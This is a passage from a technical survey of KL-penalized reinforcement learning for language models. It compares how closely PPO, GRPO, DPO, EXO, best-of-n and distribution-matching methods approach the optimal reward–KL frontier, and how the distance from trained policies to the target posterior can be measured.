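With a 0/1 reward, the optimal policies under both directions of KL keep the reference model's proportions among correct answers, so the difference must come from training or from the network's limits. At the policy that plain gradient ascent reaches at 99% accuracy on the three-answer prompt, forward KL pulls the ratio between the correct answers back toward the reference model's more than four times as strongly as reverse KL, the usual penalty, does at the same β. As the rare answer's probability approaches zero, reverse KL's pull on its logit fades, because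 the gradient is multiplied by that probability. Forward KL keeps pushing the logit up at a rate that approaches 0.05β, where 0.05 is the rare answer's probability under the reference model.

### What limits drift when β is zero

A run without a KL penalty still has several limits on drift, but after the first update none of them refers to the starting model. One is clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one in each round. DAPO reports that an upper limit of 1.2 held back improbable tokens, and raises it to 1.28. Under the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in a round, while one at 0.9 had no effective limit. At the new limit, a token that gained the full 28% every round would go from 0.01 to 0.9 in 19 rounds, so over a run of thousands of steps, clipping affects the speed of drift much more than the distance.

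Small learning rates matter more directly. DAPO used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in each round. In Lian's PPO runs, the policy became confident sooner and accuracy fluctuated more at higher learning rates. Short runs also help, because stopping early on the ideal path is equivalent to adding a KL penalty.

The reward signal also weakens as the model improves, because more groups contain only correct responses and produce no update. DAPO replaces these groups with mixed ones, so training slows less and more of the updates push in the direction that distorts the ratio. In Kaddour's experiments, the gradients of ordinary GRPO stayed large after the error had levelled off at 12.7%, even with a penalty for moving away from the recent policy.

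Numerical rounding can stop some parameter updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL appeared to change only a small fraction of the model's parameters, but traced this to a 16-bit number format too coarse to record many of the tiny updates. Training in 32-bit precision removed the effect without changing performance, so rounding probably does little to limit how far RL moves the model.

### How far do unpenalized runs move?

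Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift in RL runs with β = 0. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with the Dr. GRPO loss, 64 responses per prompt and one pass over the data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on fixed examples, such as correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They measured drift as KL($\pi_0$‖π) on prompts from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and π is the trained model.

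Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL reached the same accuracy with a much smaller divergence and kept more of the model's earlier abilities. In the science task, a version of RL that learned only from correct samples behaved much like GRPO. Two methods that trained on fixed data, including one that used wrong answers as negative examples, moved further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own samples.

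The divergence also predicted how much the model forgot. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while the fit for language models explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes only the 96% figure.

Imitating another model's solutions is a weak baseline, because those solutions may look nothing like what the starting model would write. A harder test is to compare RL with the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate that policy exactly in their digit experiment. The task was to classify a digit as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so each image had five correct answers. The closest fully correct policy is again the filtered model.

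When they trained the network on labels drawn from this distribution, it forgot less than the network trained with RL did at the same accuracy. So RL without a penalty came closer to the filtered model than ordinary fine-tuning did, but didn't reach it. The three-answer calculation would suggest this outcome, but the digit network shares its parameters across images, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the remaining gap.

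## Reward–KL curves measured for PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n

Shenfeld and colleagues could compare RL with the ideal policy because their digit task had only ten possible answers. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so researchers usually plot reward against KL for several training methods and see which curve is highest. Without the optimal frontier on the same plot, readers can't tell whether even the highest curve is far below the best achievable reward.

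### DPO against PPO on movie reviews

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the tilted posterior, for which β times the log-ratio equals the reward minus β log Z. For two responses to the same prompt, the β log Z terms cancel, so the difference in reward depends only on the policy and the reference model. The usual model of preferences says that people choose one response over another with probability σ(reward difference), where σ is the logistic function. DPO therefore trains the policy itself to predict the choices, using the loss

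$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. On the three-answer prompt at β = 0.5, the posterior's log-ratios are 1.18 for a correct answer and −0.82 for the wrong one. The difference is 2, and multiplying by β gives 1. σ(1) is 73%, which is how often annotators would prefer an answer with reward 1 to one with reward 0. Given enough comparisons of every pair, the minimum of the DPO loss is the tilted posterior, so DPO and PPO have the same target.

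Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. They did 22 training runs, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and a target KL between 3 and 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps they measured the true reward and the KL of whole responses, summed over tokens, on test prompts.

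DPO had the highest reward at every KL, above both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Since no policy can lie above the frontier, the second version of PPO must have been below it, even with a perfect reward. The experiment doesn't show how far below the frontier it was, or how close DPO came.

The labels in this experiment were noiseless because the classifier always preferred the continuation it scored as more positive. With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. DPO's β therefore didn't set a final temperature in the usual way, and its curve shows reward and KL during training rather than at convergence.

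### Comparisons using P3O and EXO

A few months later, the order of DPO and PPO changed in a different test. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2023) introduced P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and updates the policy in proportion to the difference in their rewards. A constant added to every reward on a prompt cancels in this difference, whereas PPO's critic has to learn it. The constant doesn't change the tilted posterior, so in principle it affects only PPO's path to that target.

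They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and models of 1 and 6 billion parameters to answer questions from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Every 500 updates they measured KL and reward on 200 test prompts for summarization and 280 for question answering. The reward was the score from the learned reward model that training optimized, so overoptimization would not lower it. They also changed DPO to use the reward model during training instead of a fixed set of preference pairs.

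This online DPO reached a higher reward than PPO but used KL less efficiently. On summarization, it needed 25% more KL than one version of P3O to reach the same reward. On question answering, P3O had a higher reward than PPO and online DPO at the same KL, for both model sizes. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves the policy toward its target without ensuring that each step improves the trade-off between reward and KL.

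Their summarization curves were nearly straight when plotted against KL. The optimal frontier rises with the square root of KL near the reference model, so a straight line from the starting point can touch it at most once more, and most of the line must lie below it. However, a straight-line fit over a limited range may hide some curvature.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also uses film reviews, to test a method called EXO. EXO draws K responses from the starting model and gives them two sets of weights, one proportional to the policy's probability divided by the reference probability and the other to $e^{r/\beta}$. It minimizes the KL from the first set to the second. If the draws are the wrong answer and the common correct answer, the policy weights before training are 0.50 and 0.50, while the reward weights at β = 0.5 are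 0.12 and 0.88. The two sets agree for every possible sample only if the policy is the tilted posterior.

Ji and colleagues also generalized DPO to K responses, which reverses the direction of this KL. The DPO loss is also minimized at the posterior, so a fully flexible policy trained to convergence would give identical curves under both losses. The measured curves differed when they evaluated checkpoints on 512 review openings with four samples each. EXO had more reward than DPO and PPO at the same KL. EXO's curve settled as K grew, while DPO's improved at K = 4 and got worse at K = 8. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the network being unable to represent the posterior exactly, which makes the result depend on the direction of the KL.

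On Reddit summaries, they trained 2.8-billion-parameter models and compared the methods by win rate.

| Method | Training signal | Wins against the starting model, judged by the reward model | Wins against the preferred summary in the dataset, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 92.5% | 55.0% |
| DPO | Reward model | 82.7% | 41.0% |
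| PPO | Reward model | 93.2% | 52.0% |
| EXO | Reward model | 97.3% | 64.0% |
| Best-of-128 | Reward model, no training | 99.3% | 60.0% |

PPO clearly beat both versions of DPO here. Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite on the same kind of task with a 6-billion-parameter model. In GPT-4's comparisons with human-written summaries, DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%.

A win rate against the starting model also implies a minimum KL. Gui and colleagues' formula for the best win rate at each KL gives a minimum of 2.6 nats for EXO's 97.3% and 1.7 nats for PPO's 93.2%, though the trained models' actual KL could be much higher. Best-of-128 has a KL of at most 3.9 nats and should win 128/129 of the time, or 99.2%, which is close to the measured value.

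### When well-tuned PPO wins

Xu et al. (2024) argued that PPO had done badly in academic comparisons because of how researchers had implemented it. PPO beat DPO in all their tests, which ranged from dialogue to competitive programming. Their 34-billion-parameter PPO model scored 22.4% on contest problems, compared with 16.4% for the earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

They also gave a theoretical argument against DPO. Any policy that is optimal for a reward model fitted to the preference data also minimizes the DPO loss, but some policies that minimize the DPO loss are not optimal for any such reward model, because the loss depends only on responses in the dataset.

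Suppose the annotators of the three-answer prompt compare only the wrong answer with the common correct one. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. A policy that gives 0.21 to the wrong answer, 0.29 to the common correct one and 0.50 to the rare one has exactly the same loss as the posterior at β = 0.5. Its KL from the reference model is 1.06 nats instead of 0.47, and if the rare answer were wrong, the policy would be wrong 71% of the time. Xu and colleagues tested for this effect with eight prompts and eight possible responses. In one case DPO raised the probability of a response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO avoided this.

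The theorem compares DPO's possible solutions with the exact optimum that PPO aims for, but doesn't prove that a real PPO run reaches it. On a real safety dataset, Xu and colleagues found that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the preference data and the model's own responses. The film-review task had little such mismatch, which may partly explain why DPO did well there.

### Why the comparisons disagree

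Differences in tuning account for some of the disagreement, since Xu and colleagues' ablation showed how much PPO depends on its implementation. Rafailov and colleagues tuned the version of PPO that had the true reward, but for dialogue they used an existing PPO-trained model, which did no better than its base model. They then used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. This probably overstated PPO's performance, since best-of-n has a much better reward–KL trade-off than PPO in the measurements below.

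The name DPO also covers several methods. Rafailov and colleagues trained on fixed pairs, Wu and colleagues added a reward model and new responses during training, and Ji and colleagues tested both fixed pairs and a version with K scored responses. If one version outperforms another method, that doesn't show that the others would. The curves also can't be compared directly, because the studies used different rewards, response lengths and sampling temperatures.

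Many comparisons score reward or task success but not KL. For example, *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares preference methods under the same conditions, using a 340-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. It ranks the trained Llama 3 models by average reward and by win rate against the starting model. These rankings measure how well a method optimizes the reward model's preferences, but a method can rank higher just by moving further from the reference model.

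In Wu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with P3O, DPO had slightly higher average reward, but it won only 45.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 49.5% judged by the reward model. DPO also had considerably higher KL, which they suggest may have lowered the quality of its text. They compared each method's highest-reward checkpoint, so a DPO checkpoint with lower KL might have done better.

### PPO and GRPO against the computed frontier

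In May 2026 Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these methods with an estimate of the frontier itself. They used two tasks:

- For summarization they started from Pythia-1B, already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, with a reward model of the same size.
- For safety they started from Zephyr-7B and used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

They estimated the frontier by reweighting 10,000 responses per prompt, as described earlier. Each PPO or GRPO curve came from the checkpoints of one run. Each best-of-n point used a different n, and they computed its KL with the estimator from Beirami and colleagues.

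Best-of-n stayed close to the frontier, but PPO and GRPO were well below it at every KL. The table shows the highest reward gain each method reached within the frontier's KL range, and that gain as a share of the frontier's highest gain.

| | Safety, 0 to 9.14 nats | Summarization, 0 to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
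| Best PPO run | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| Number of runs | 13 GRPO, 13 PPO | 15 GRPO, 15 PPO |

The main figure omits the two best PPO summarization runs because they were too noisy. It instead shows a run with a gain of 0.187, which is 48% of the frontier's highest value.

These percentages don't compare the methods at equal KL. A run that reached its highest reward at 5 nats should be compared with the frontier at 5 nats, which is lower than at 9. As a rough estimate, if the frontier rose with the square root of KL, a gain of 2.117 on the safety task would need about 5.4 nats. A GRPO policy with that gain at 9.14 nats would then have an excess KL of about 3.8 nats.

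The estimated frontier is probably too low at high KL, for the reason given earlier. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest of 10,000 draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, but the true frontier at log 10,000 = 9.21 nats is 4.29 standard deviations above it. The estimate would be about 10% too low there.

### What holds PPO and GRPO below the frontier

Optimization seems to explain at least part of the gap, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues see as a structural limitation of current RL methods. In their safety-task runs, raising PPO's learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ cut the highest gain from 1.908 to 0.918, with the other listed settings unchanged. The tilted posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so runs that had converged to it would not differ this much in gain.

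The effect of β on GRPO supports the same conclusion. In the summarization runs with eight responses per prompt and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a stronger penalty generally gave more reward within the KL range.

| β | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.243 | 0.257 | 0.276 | 0.282 |

If training followed the ideal path, every run would move along the frontier, and a weaker penalty would only let it go further. Weakening the penalty would then never reduce the highest gain within a fixed KL range. The table fits a different explanation, in which training adds KL that doesn't raise the reward and the penalty removes some of it. Gao and colleagues' penalized PPO runs fit the same pattern.

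Critic errors in PPO could also contribute, as could GRPO's division by the standard deviation or a K3 penalty in the loss, since both tasks have graded rewards. No run removes only one of these components, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap.

PPO may also have needed more tuning. Its listed batch sizes were 32 on safety and between 32 and 128 on summarization, while Huang and colleagues used 512 for summarization.

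Another possible cause is that best-of-n uses the reward model at test time to score its draws for each prompt, while a trained policy has to produce a good response without any scores. Even if the policy matched the posterior on every training prompt, some of the gap on new prompts would come from poor generalization.

Choosing the best run from each sweep favours PPO and GRPO, so it can't explain why they fall short of the frontier, but it does make their ranking against each other unreliable. On the safety task, the best GRPO run beat the best PPO run by only 0.033, while the highest gains of two GRPO runs with identical listed settings differed by 0.195 (2.104 and 1.909). The experiment covers only two tasks and models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, so it gives little indication of how the gap to the frontier changes with scale.

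### The cost of best-of-n and how to train it into a policy

Best-of-n needs no training, but it has to generate and score n responses for every query. By the formula for its KL, reaching 2 nats takes about 19 responses, 4 nats about 150 and 8 nats about 8,100. Each additional nat multiplies the number of responses by about 2.7. For this reason, Rafailov and colleagues call the method impractical even for moderate n, although it is useful as a baseline.

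Methods such as BoNBoN and BOND, whose name stands for best-of-n distillation, train a policy to imitate best-of-n so that one draw per query is enough. When no two responses have the same reward, the earlier factor $n\,u^{n-1}$, where u is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower, gives the log-ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=(n-1)\log u+\log n$$

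This is the straight line that defines a tilted posterior, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). For best-of-4, β is 1/3. An RL algorithm with that reward and penalty has best-of-4 as its optimum, but it can miss this optimum in all the ways that ordinary RLHF misses its own.

Log u also has to be estimated. With 16 reference responses per prompt, a response that beats all of them gets the same estimate whether it is in the top 5% or the top 0.01%. A response that beats none of them would get the logarithm of zero, so the program has to set a lower limit.

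The alternative is to fine-tune the policy on the winning responses. Wu and colleagues describe RAFT, a 2023 method that does this repeatedly. If each round fits the winners perfectly, three rounds of best-of-4 give the same distribution as best-of-64, with a KL of about 3.2 nats from the initial policy, but each round needs only four draws per prompt. As with reference resets, errors in one round carry over to the next.

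Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test a distilled policy, so their curves don't show how much of best-of-n's efficiency would remain after training. The EXO results partly address this. With one draw per query, the policy trained on the reward model beat the dataset's preferred summary 76.4% of the time according to that reward model, compared with 75.8% for best-of-128. However, the comparison doesn't give the trained policy's KL.

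### Curves for reasoning models

All of these comparisons either use a learned or classifier reward or report scores, such as code test results, without KL. The closest measurement for a reasoning model with a verifiable reward is Tang and Munos's plot of training reward against KL on MATH, which compares different KL gradients with each other but not with a frontier.

The frontier would be easier to estimate there than for a learned reward, because with a 0/1 reward it depends only on how often the reference model solves each prompt. Suppose the success rate is 20% on half the prompts and 80% on the other half. At β = 0.5, the posterior's accuracy is 65% on the first half and 97% on the second, for an average of 81% at a KL of 0.30 nats. Varying β traces the whole frontier.

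A trained model could appear above this estimated frontier if it solved prompts that the reference model never solved in the sample. On the other prompts, splitting the measured KL into the success-rate and rearrangement terms described earlier would show how much of the gap to the frontier comes from changes in wording or length.

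## Measured distance from trained policies to the posterior

A reward–KL plot shows how far a policy lies below the frontier, but not how far it is from the particular posterior that training aimed at. Rearranging the gap identity gives that distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\log Z$$

Samples from the trained policy are enough to estimate the first two terms. The third depends only on the reward and the reference model, so samples from the reference model are enough to estimate it.

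On the three-answer prompt, the run that stopped at t = 2 with β = 0.5 has an accuracy of 47% and a KL from the reference model of 0.183 nats, and log Z is 0.823. Its distance to the posterior is 0.183 − 0.939 + 0.823 = 0.067 nats, where 0.939 is the accuracy divided by β.

The distance alone doesn't show whether the policy has the wrong temperature or the wrong shape. It is the sum of the policy's excess KL, which is the shape error, and the temperature error, which is the KL to the target from the posterior with the same expected reward as the policy. The early-stopped policy has no excess KL, so its 0.067 nats are all temperature error. For the misshapen policy (0.35, 0.63 and 0.02) and a target of β = 0.25, the distance is 0.12 nats of shape error plus 0.34 nats of temperature error.

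Changing β affects only the temperature part, so the excess KL is the policy's distance from the nearest tilted posterior. On a reward–KL plot, this distance is the horizontal gap between the policy and the frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give only reward and KL, but their PPO and GRPO curves therefore imply a minimum distance from every posterior.

### Why log Z comes out too low

The frontier estimate described earlier computes log Z as the logarithm of the average $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses sampled from the reference model. The average is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is too low in expectation, because underestimating the average lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

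The error is large when the posterior is far from the reference model. On the prompt with a fourth answer (probability one in a million, reward 10), the true log Z at β = 0.5 is 6.19. A sample of 10,000 responses misses that answer 99% of the time, and the estimate of log Z is then about 0.82. With that estimate, a policy that never learned the fourth answer appears to be 0 nats from the posterior, when the true distance is 5.37.

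For a better policy, the same error can produce a negative distance, which is impossible. If training had found the fourth answer and reached the true posterior, the formula with log Z = 0.82 would give a distance of −5.37 nats. A clearly negative estimate therefore means that the reference sample missed an answer the policy found.

The trained policy's samples can also estimate log Z. Give each response the weight

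$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The average weight is Z, and the distance is the logarithm of the average weight minus the average of the logarithms. For the early-stopped policy, the weight is 3.15 for a correct answer and 1.51 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the average is 0.823 and the average of the logarithms is 0.756, so the distance is again 0.067. At the posterior every response has the same weight, so any spread in the weights shows that the policy differs from the posterior. But equal weights in a sample are weak evidence that the policy has reached the posterior if it never samples some good response, because that response's weight is missing from the sample.

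### Sampling from both ends

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound log Z from above as well. The lower bound uses K ordinary draws. For the upper bound, one of the K draws must come from the posterior, which makes the expected logarithm too high instead of too low. The table shows the simplest version, where the other K − 1 draws come from the reference model, for the three-answer prompt.

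| Draws K | Expected lower bound on log Z | Expected upper bound on log Z | Implied distance of the early-stopped policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.30 | −0.36 to 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

With ten draws, the lower bound alone would suggest that this policy matches the posterior. On the four-answer prompt with 10,000 draws, the expected lower and upper bounds are 0.92 and 10.75, and the gap between them reveals the failure that the lower bound alone does not show.

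Exact posterior samples are hard to get. Rejection sampling works when the highest reward is known, but it takes too many draws when the posterior is far from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues use another method when the target is a true Bayesian posterior. For reviews conditioned on a star rating, for example, one can draw a review from the reference model and then sample a rating from a classifier's probabilities for that review. The review is then an exact sample from the posterior for that rating. This doesn't help with an ordinary RLHF reward, because the evidence is fixed in advance, and drawing samples until it occurs by chance is rejection sampling again.

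Twisted sequential Monte Carlo reduces the number of draws by intervening while the text is still incomplete. It is a particle filter that extends K partial responses in parallel, copying some and dropping others. After each new token, it weights each partial response by the change in a learned "twist function", which estimates the average exponentiated reward over the possible completions.

In the version of the three-answer prompt where the first token is X or Y, X always leads to the rare correct answer and has an ideal twist of 7.39. Y usually leads to the wrong answer and has an ideal twist of 2.01. A partial response that starts with X therefore gets 3.7 times the weight of one that starts with Y, before either answer is complete. For the upper bound, the exact posterior sample takes one of the K places and is always kept in the copying step.

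An exact posterior sample also makes the opposite divergence measurable:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{r}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\log Z$$

Log Z enters this divergence with a minus sign, so underestimating log Z makes it look too large and the usual divergence look too small. Log Z cancels in the sum of the two. For the early-stopped policy, the two divergences are 0.067 and 0.065 nats.

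Zhao and colleagues recommend the opposite divergence, KL($\pi^*$‖π), for detecting responses that PPO has dropped. A policy that gave the three answers probabilities of 0.35, 0.6499 and 0.0001 would have a KL(π‖$\pi^*$) of only 0.19 nats at β = 0.5, but a KL($\pi^*$‖π) of 1.06 nats. They applied their evaluation methods to sampling undesirable text from a pretrained model, writing reviews with varied sentiment, and filling in missing text.

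### Reinforcement learning against distribution matching

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how far models trained by several methods were from a known target distribution. They started from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Six of their ten tasks required every text to have a particular feature: the word "amazing", the word "WikiLeaks", vocabulary from politics or science, or positive or negative sentiment. The target for each of these tasks is GPT-2 conditioned on the feature, the filtered model of the earlier sections. GPT-2 writes "amazing" in about one text in 10,000 and "WikiLeaks" in one in 100,000, so these two targets are 9.2 and 11.5 nats from GPT-2.

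Distribution matching trains a policy π directly toward such a target by minimizing KL(target‖π). Its gradient resembles a policy gradient in which the reward for a text is the target's unnormalized probability divided by the policy's. Korbak and colleagues subtracted Z, the target's normalizing constant, from this ratio as a baseline, which makes every sample's update zero when the policy matches the target. They compared the method, with and without the baseline, to plain policy gradient and to the KL-penalized RL of Ziegler and colleagues.

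Plain policy gradient soon produced the required feature, but the policy moved far from GPT-2 and its texts became repetitive. The KL penalty limited the drift, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable. Distribution matching stayed much closer to GPT-2 and kept the texts varied. Adding the baseline brought the policy even closer to the target.

The comparison favours distribution matching, which minimizes the reported distance. The optimum of KL-penalized RL is instead a tilted posterior, which gives some probability to texts without the feature. The two targets are close, though. A tilted posterior in which 90% of texts have the feature is only log(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats from the filtered model, and it keeps GPT-2's proportions among the texts that have it. The lost diversity therefore suggests that the penalized runs hadn't reached their own optimum either.

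Distribution matching also has sampling problems. On the "amazing" task with batches of 256, the version with a baseline needed a million samples to reach a 50% success rate, and the version without one never reached it. With batches of 2,048, the baseline version needed four million. The method also provides another way to measure distance, because the average absolute value of the baselined reward, divided by Z, is twice the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. That share is 18% for the early-stopped policy and its posterior. In the reported distribution matching runs, this measure fell during training.

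The remaining four tasks included targets that a reward on individual texts cannot express, such as mentioning a woman in exactly half of all texts. Korbak's thesis therefore describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching. The thesis also extends the method to translation, summarization and code generation, where each prompt has its own target.

### The distribution among correct answers

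Reasoning RL with a 0/1 reward allows a simpler test, which is to check whether training preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers. Any change in them is an error of shape. The test doesn't require β or log Z, and it also applies to runs without a KL penalty if the ideal is taken to be the reference model filtered to correct answers.

The distance among correct answers, $D_{\text{correct}}$, comes from three steps:

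1. Sample the trained policy and keep the correct responses.
2. Average their log-ratios between the policy and the reference model.
3. Subtract log(p/$p_{\text{ref}}$), where p and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the two accuracies.

For the misshapen policy, the average log-ratio is 1.36 and log(0.65/0.20) is 1.18, so the distance is 0.18 nats. Repeating the calculation with correct responses from the reference model gives the divergence in the opposite direction, which is 0.33 nats. Divergence in this direction is more sensitive to the loss of the rare answer.

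For long solutions, this number would include every change in wording and length, so a large value wouldn't prove that the policy had lost a method of solution. Grouping the correct responses by method and comparing each method's share would isolate that loss, although somebody would have to define the methods. The formula also fails when the estimated $p_{\text{ref}}$ is zero, which usually happens with 100 samples if the reference model solves the prompt once in 1,000 attempts.

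In August 2026, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turned this distance into a penalty. The method, CoKL, replaces the usual KL term with the divergence between the two models' distributions among correct answers:

$$J_{\text{CoKL}}(\pi)=p-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+}\big)$$

The plus signs mean "conditioned on being correct". For every positive β, the optimum is the filtered model, which is 100% accurate and keeps correct answers in their original proportions. The ordinary KL penalty reaches that policy only in the limit β → 0. The paper treats the resulting accuracy shortfall as a defect, but at β = 0.001 the tilted posterior's shortfall is practically zero on any prompt the reference model can solve at all.

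CoKL's more useful property is its gradient, which raises the probability of correct answers sampled from the reference model and lowers the probability of correct answers sampled from the policy. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient on the rare answer's logit approaches 0.25β as that answer's probability falls to zero. This is five times the limit given earlier for a forward KL penalty over all answers.

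The team, from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University, measured the distance among correct answers in a small artificial problem. A network chose among 200 actions, 12 of them correct for each type of input, and initially put about 10% of its probability on the correct ones. The team compared CoKL with four other penalties and with unpenalized training, using 14 penalty strengths and five random seeds. At a final accuracy near 96%, CoKL covered more of the correct actions and had a much smaller divergence among them.

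This experiment is good evidence that training can miss the shape of the posterior even under favourable conditions. The team used exact expected rewards and exact penalties, which rules out sampling noise, faulty estimators and reward normalization. In theory, the optima for forward and reverse KL both have zero divergence among correct actions. On an input with 10% initial accuracy, a converged reverse-KL run would reach 96% accuracy with no such divergence at β = 0.19, which is within the range the team tested. The measured divergence must therefore come from stopping after 1,000 steps or from parameters that all inputs share.

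### Training toward the filtered reference

Another approach is to train the whole policy toward the filtered model. The forward divergence from that target splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+})+\log\frac{1}{p}$$

The first is the CoKL penalty and the second rewards accuracy, so fitting the policy to correct responses from the reference model reduces the penalty and improves accuracy.

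*Whatever Remains Must Be True* trains toward the same target with α-divergences, which interpolate between the two directions of KL. In one common form,

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,\pi)=\frac{1-\sum_y q(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi(y)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

where q is the target. As α approaches 1 this becomes KL(q‖π), and as α approaches 0 it becomes KL(π‖q), which is infinite for a filtered target. Any α in between gives a finite loss.

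α determines which errors matter more. Suppose policy A gives the three answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.965 and 0.025, and policy B gives 0.10, 0.675 and 0.225. A is more accurate, while B preserves the proportions between the correct answers. At α = 0.1, A is closer to the filtered model (a divergence of 0.31 against 1.01). At α = 0.9, B is closer (0.12 against 0.36). On a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, the paper reports state-of-the-art trade-offs between precision and coverage, with the largest advantage over earlier methods in coverage.

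The CoKL paper compares both ideas on Qwen3 models. It trains each model on mathematics, freezes a copy as the reference, and then trains on general chat while applying the penalty only to mathematics prompts. The table shows the average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Training on chat | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9% | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 4.1% | 35.0% | 56.0% |
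| Reverse KL, all responses | 34.4% | 41.2% | 23.6% |
| Forward KL, all responses | 35.8% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
| Forward KL, correct responses only | 36.8% | 52.2% | 62.2% |
| CoKL | 36.4% | 52.5% | 62.2% |

The three forward penalties are within about a point of each other at every model size. CoKL's advantage is mainly in chat on the smallest model, where its reward was 74.4, compared with 69.3 for forward KL on correct responses. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the rewards were 51.3 and 51.1, respectively.

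The largest model was far worse at mathematics when trained with a reverse KL penalty than when trained with no penalty. The optimum of the penalized objective can't explain this, because the penalty on mathematics prompts is smallest when the model keeps its old behaviour on them. A failure of estimation or optimization is more likely, especially since the team tuned the penalty strength only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

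The team argues that the models forgot more through drift among correct answers than through a loss of total correct probability. Average accuracy can't support this claim because it is the total correct probability, which fell from 45.9% to 4.1% for the smallest model when trained without a penalty. A model could lose most of its solution methods without any change in accuracy. Calculating $D_{\text{correct}}$ for these models, as the team did for the 200 actions, would test the claim.

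### Where the measurements stop

| Work | Model | Task | Distance reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos | 100 separately adjustable responses | Random rewards | Policy to posterior |
| *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | Small network, 200 actions | Choosing a correct action | Among correct actions |
| Korbak and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 117 million parameters | Required words, topics and sentiment | Filtered model to policy |
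| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion parameters | Summarization and safety | None, only reward and KL from the reference |
| *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Mathematics, then chat | None, only scores |

The largest language model in this table with a measured distance has 117 million parameters and writes short texts without a prompt. The two larger-scale studies do not calculate the distance, and neither covers programming, tool use or solutions of tens of thousands of tokens.

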